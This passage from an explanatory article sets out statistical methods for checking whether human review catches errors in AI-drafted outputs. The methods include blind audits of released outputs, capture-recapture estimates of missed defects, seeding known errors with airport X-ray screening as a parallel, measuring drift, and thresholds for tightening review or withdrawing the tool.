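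The usual correction also assumes that only the test result influenced who got checked. Newer methods, such as those in Arifin and Yusof's *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (2025), are meant to give more precise estimates but belong to a family that makes a similar assumption. The assumption fails if reviewers send auditors the cases that made them uneasy. Drawing the audit sample at random from everything the organisation releases avoids the problem.

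### A protocol

A test of the whole pipeline has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as a defect and what escape rate the organisation will tolerate.
2. Ask independent people to audit a random sample of released outputs blind.
3. Put known errors into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch.
4. Audit some drafts as they were before review, for comparison.
5. Record how long reviewers spend on each output.
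6. Repeat the test after any change of model, prompt, judge or workload.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations in its audit guidance *Human review* to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. The guidance concerns AI decisions about people, but a team that uses a meeting summariser can document the same things.

Lijo counts as a defect anything the task's owner would send back. That is a good starting point, but auditors also need borderline examples that show, for instance, whether "the team agreed on June" is a defect when the team was only leaning towards June. Before the audit, the organisation should set its tolerance from the cost of an escaped defect, as in the adequacy condition. Otherwise it may settle on whatever tolerance the results meet.

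### Blind audits of released outputs

In a blind audit, the auditor compares the summary that readers received with the recording or transcript. The auditor doesn't know whether the judge flagged the summary or what the reviewer changed, since knowing either could influence the auditor's verdict.

Suppose the auditors find no defects in 300 summaries. If the true escape rate were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 0.99%. The team can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its released summaries are defective. For any audit that finds no defects, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs audited. If the auditors instead find three defects in the 300 summaries, the best estimate of the escape rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

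An audit will often find defects even when the pipeline is good. If the true escape rate is 0.5%, half of a 1% tolerance, a sample of 300 summaries has only a 22% chance of containing no defects. The team would need to audit about 2,000 summaries to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%.

An audit takes nearly 40 minutes for the transcript of an hour-long meeting, so even 300 audits take about 200 hours. A small organisation can spread the audits over several months if nothing important changes in the meantime. It can also audit more of the summaries with high risk scores and weight the results, as when correcting a judge.

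Auditors miss defects too. If they catch only 80%, a clean audit of 300 shows only that the escape rate is below 1.24%.

### Estimating what the auditors missed

Two auditors who check the same outputs separately can estimate how many defects neither of them found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If many of the second group are marked, the first catch must have included much of the population.

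Suppose one auditor finds 30 defects and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The first auditor found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If the first auditor also found 75% of all defects, there are 30 / 0.75 = 40 in total. In general,

estimated total = (defects found by A × defects found by B) / defects found by both.

Together the auditors found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different defects, so about four remain. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples. It adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 39.8 here.

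The estimate assumes that every defect is equally easy for a given auditor to find. It is too low when both auditors miss the same hard defects. Suppose there are 62 defects, 32 easy to find and 30 hard. One auditor finds 27 easy defects and three hard ones, and the other finds 21 easy defects and three hard ones. On average they would have about 18 defects in common, so the formula still gives a total of 40. That implies four defects are left to find, when there are actually 26. Omissions could easily produce this pattern.

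Real inspections show the same bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) applied several versions of the method to inspections of software requirements. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. With only two auditors, the results also can't show how far their misses overlap. For that reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts, recommends using at least three sources.

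False findings cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how misread genetic samples create "ghost" animals that are never recaptured, which inflates population estimates. If six of the first auditor's 30 defects were matters of taste, the formula should have used 24, and the estimate would be 32. The auditors should settle which findings are real, and which describe the same defect, before calculating the estimate.

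With two auditors, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum. If it implies that many defects remain, the team has good reason to audit again, but a low result doesn't show that few remain.

### Seeded errors

An audit measures the errors that escape but doesn't show why they escape. To measure the reviewers' detection rate directly, the team can place known defects, called seeded errors, in the review queue. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 74%.

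In the earlier example, 300 corrections in a month could mean 200 escapes or 1,200. A detection rate of 45% to 74% narrows that to between about 110 and 360, if seeded errors are as hard to catch as genuine ones.

The errors must also resemble the ones that reach reviewers. To keep the escape rate within 1% in the running example, reviewers have to catch at least a third of the defects that the judge passes. To test this, a team should run each candidate error through the judge and use only those that it passes. Thirty catches out of 50 would then be enough, since even the lower end of the confidence interval is above a third.

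### What airports have learned

Airports have seeded errors for many years. Software called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. When officers press the alarm button, they learn at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, they examine the X-ray again without it.

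*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who detected more projected images were more likely to pass the covert tests, so performance on the projections at least partly reflects the ability to detect real items.

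But officers detected 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they detected of the projections. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who detects 90% of projections should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. An earlier study they cite found that officers considered about a third of the projections unrealistic. The method is therefore better for comparing people, or for following one group over time, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

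Judging one officer also takes many projections. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per officer for a reliable first indication of performance, and several hundred for a measure reliable enough to fairly affect someone's job. The number required rose over the four years as average detection approached 90% and officers' scores became harder to tell apart. Officers may have improved or come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.

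A manager who reviews 15 summaries a day, with errors seeded in 3% of them, would take almost a year to see 100 seeded errors. A reviewer who catches six errors out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Most teams should therefore pool their reviewers' results and report a detection rate for the group.

### Making seeded errors realistic

Seeded errors can be much easier to find than genuine ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 100 samples with injected bugs and 50 real bug fixes. The best reviewer's F1 score was 0.847 on the injected bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

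Much of that gap has other causes. The real changes were far longer (a median of 117 lines, compared with 5), and software rather than people decided where the bugs were. On a separate benchmark of 50 real changes with problems that people had identified, the same reviewer scored 0.364, still less than half its score on injected bugs. None of these tests involved human reviewers, but the difference between projections and covert tests at the airport suggests that people also catch artificial errors more easily, though by a smaller margin.

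One reason is that planted errors can contain accidental clues. When Lijo replaced a company's figure with another company's, the same number appeared twice in the brief. In reviews where it looked up at least one line, the AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers, warns that unnatural wording may give them away. People who rated 50 of the passages found that they fitted the surrounding text imperfectly.

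The share of errors that reviewers catch in a test also depends on the mix of errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI system that looked for errors planted in scientific papers caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. If reviewers catch 90% of blatant errors and 40% of subtle ones, they will catch 65% overall in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 50% in a test with four subtle errors for each blatant one. A team should report a separate rate for each kind of error, especially omissions and changes of meaning.

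The best source of defects to test reviewers with is probably the team's own audits, because the defects that earlier reviewers missed are real and include subtle cases. The team can recreate them in new summaries so that reviewers don't recognise them.

Seeding can also change what it measures, because reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Seeding errors in another 3% of the summaries that the judge passes almost triples the share that are defective. If the team seeds errors for one week and then stops, its reviewers may do worse afterwards than the test suggests. Airports keep projecting images partly because regular practice with visible threats may keep officers alert.

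### Keeping seeded errors safe and fair

An error seeded in a summary to test reviewers can reach someone who acts on it, unlike the false weapons that appear only on an airport screener's screen. The software should therefore keep the original draft, hold each approved output briefly, and remove any seeded error before release. If the reviewer has edited the same passage, a person may need to restore the correct text. For code, the team should test reviewers on a separate copy that no one can merge into the live product.

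Planting errors in live work is unsuitable for some uses. A tutoring provider can test its tutors with wrong explanations if the software keeps those messages from reaching students, but the provider shouldn't plant errors in students' lessons, because students may learn them. For medical notes, Raka and colleagues propose simulated visits, after which trainees correct AI-drafted notes that contain planted errors. The trainees also rate how well they think they checked and compare that rating with the number of errors they caught.

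Reviewers should know that seeding takes place, but not which outputs contain the errors. The officers in the airport study knew about the monitoring. Secret tests could make reviewers feel tricked. Punishing individuals over a handful of results would be unfair when the margins of error are so wide, and it could also encourage people to flag everything.

Feedback needs careful wording. Buser and colleagues note that officers who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once they learn that no projection is present. Similarly, a reviewer who questions a sentence and learns that it contains no planted error may assume it is correct. The software should therefore prompt the reviewer to check the sentence against the source.

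The ICO suggests a different test, which it calls mystery shopping. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer's contribution is meaningful. This tests whether reviewers stick to a correct judgement under pressure, as well as whether they notice errors.

### Comparison with no review

Seeding errors tests whether reviewers notice defects, but not whether review improves the released outputs. Reviewers may fix an error badly or introduce a new one. To measure the overall effect, the team can save each draft before review and randomly choose whether auditors receive that draft or the released version. This lets the team compare the two without releasing unreviewed outputs.

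Suppose auditors find defects in 5% of drafts and 2% of released versions, and reviewers spend an average of three minutes on each draft. Review then takes 100 minutes per defect removed, so it is worthwhile if an escaped defect would waste more time than that. The team would need to audit about 600 drafts and 600 released versions to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large.

*For the record* (2026), a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can therefore remove most errors, but speech recognition often garbles words, which readers may notice more easily than a fluent false statement.

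Comparing AI drafts with work done entirely by hand helps show which defects matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in 50 AI drafts. Five of six doctors removed the invention, which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, but the least experienced doctor left it in. When the same doctors wrote the notes themselves, they omitted the six missing items 58% of the time, so those items were probably not very important.

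The time reviewers spend on each item helps explain the results. Reading a 300-word summary takes over a minute, so if the typical approval takes 15 seconds, most reviewers can't be reading the whole text. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have left the window open while doing something else.

### When review can stop

To show that the draft error rate is below the break-even rate, so that reviewers can stop checking, auditors have to examine drafts that no reviewer has corrected. If they find no defects, the number of audits needed for 95% confidence is

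k = ln(20) / −ln(1 − p*) ≈ 3 / p*,

where p* is the break-even error rate. For Lijo's example, with a rate of about 0.85%, this gives 352 clean drafts. A rate of 5% would need only 59, and a rate of 0.1% would need almost 3,000.

If the team finds one defect, it has to check about 560 drafts in total, with no more defects, to reach the same conclusion. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.2% has only about a 50% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. If auditors catch 80% of defects, the team needs about 440 clean drafts instead of 352.

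Lijo's experiment shows why the effort can be worthwhile. At its break-even rate of 4.5%, about 67 clean drafts would have been enough, fewer than half of the 140 it produced. In a comparison on 20 sets of company accounts, the AI reviewer still checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting with a cheaper model and then reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as using a stronger model alone.

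The result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of task that the team audited. A clean record on project meetings is weak evidence that the pipeline will work for disciplinary hearings.

### Drift between audits

A team that audits every few months needs a way to notice problems between audits. The numbers that mislead as measures of quality can still serve as alarms, because a sudden shift in them suggests that something in the pipeline has changed.

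In the running example, the judge flags 13% of 10,000 summaries a month, and chance alone would rarely move that rate by more than 0.7 percentage points. A rise to 14% is therefore worth investigating. A small audit can show whether the drafts have become worse or a new writing style is causing false alarms. For AI-drafted medical notes, Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share that doctors edit heavily and the share they leave unedited, to detect changes in how carefully doctors check the notes.

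The number of corrections is easier to interpret alongside checking time and the detection rate for seeded errors. If corrections halve while the other two stay the same, the drafts have probably improved, but if all three fall, the reviewers have probably become less careful. The ICO also asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. These logs can show whether one type of error has become more common.

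Some changes call for a new test even if every number looks normal. These include a new model version, a different prompt or judge, new kinds of meeting, and a large rise in outputs per reviewer. The team can first run the new version on source material from earlier audits, where the common mistakes are already known, and then audit fresh outputs.

### When to tighten review or withdraw the tool

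The organisation should decide in advance what it will do with each result. With a 1% tolerance and 300 audited outputs, it could use these rules:

| Defects found | What the audit shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The escape rate is below about 1% | Continue |
| 1 or 2 | The rate could be on either side of 1% | Continue and audit more |
| 3 to 6 | The rate is probably close to 1% or above it | Tighten review and audit more |
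| 7 or more | The rate is above 1%, with 95% confidence | Withdraw the tool or check everything by hand |

Tightening review could mean lowering the judge's threshold, capping the number of outputs per reviewer, or requiring a second reader. Any defect that could have caused serious harm should trigger an investigation, whatever the total. An investigation should also begin if the detection rate for seeded errors falls below what the tolerance requires.

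The ICO suggests preparing a fallback, such as manual review, and agreeing how long it will stay in place while developers fix the problem. It also expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions. Otherwise, the people who first notice a tool failing may be unable to stop it.

Withdrawing the tool only after seven defects avoids needless interruptions but slows the response when the escape rate rises. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a monthly audit of 300 summaries has only about a 40% chance of finding seven or more defects. Pooling three months of audits, with a threshold of 15 defects in 900 summaries, gives about an 80% chance of reaching the threshold. By then, at 10,000 summaries a month, about 600 defective ones will have gone out, 300 more than the organisation agreed to tolerate.
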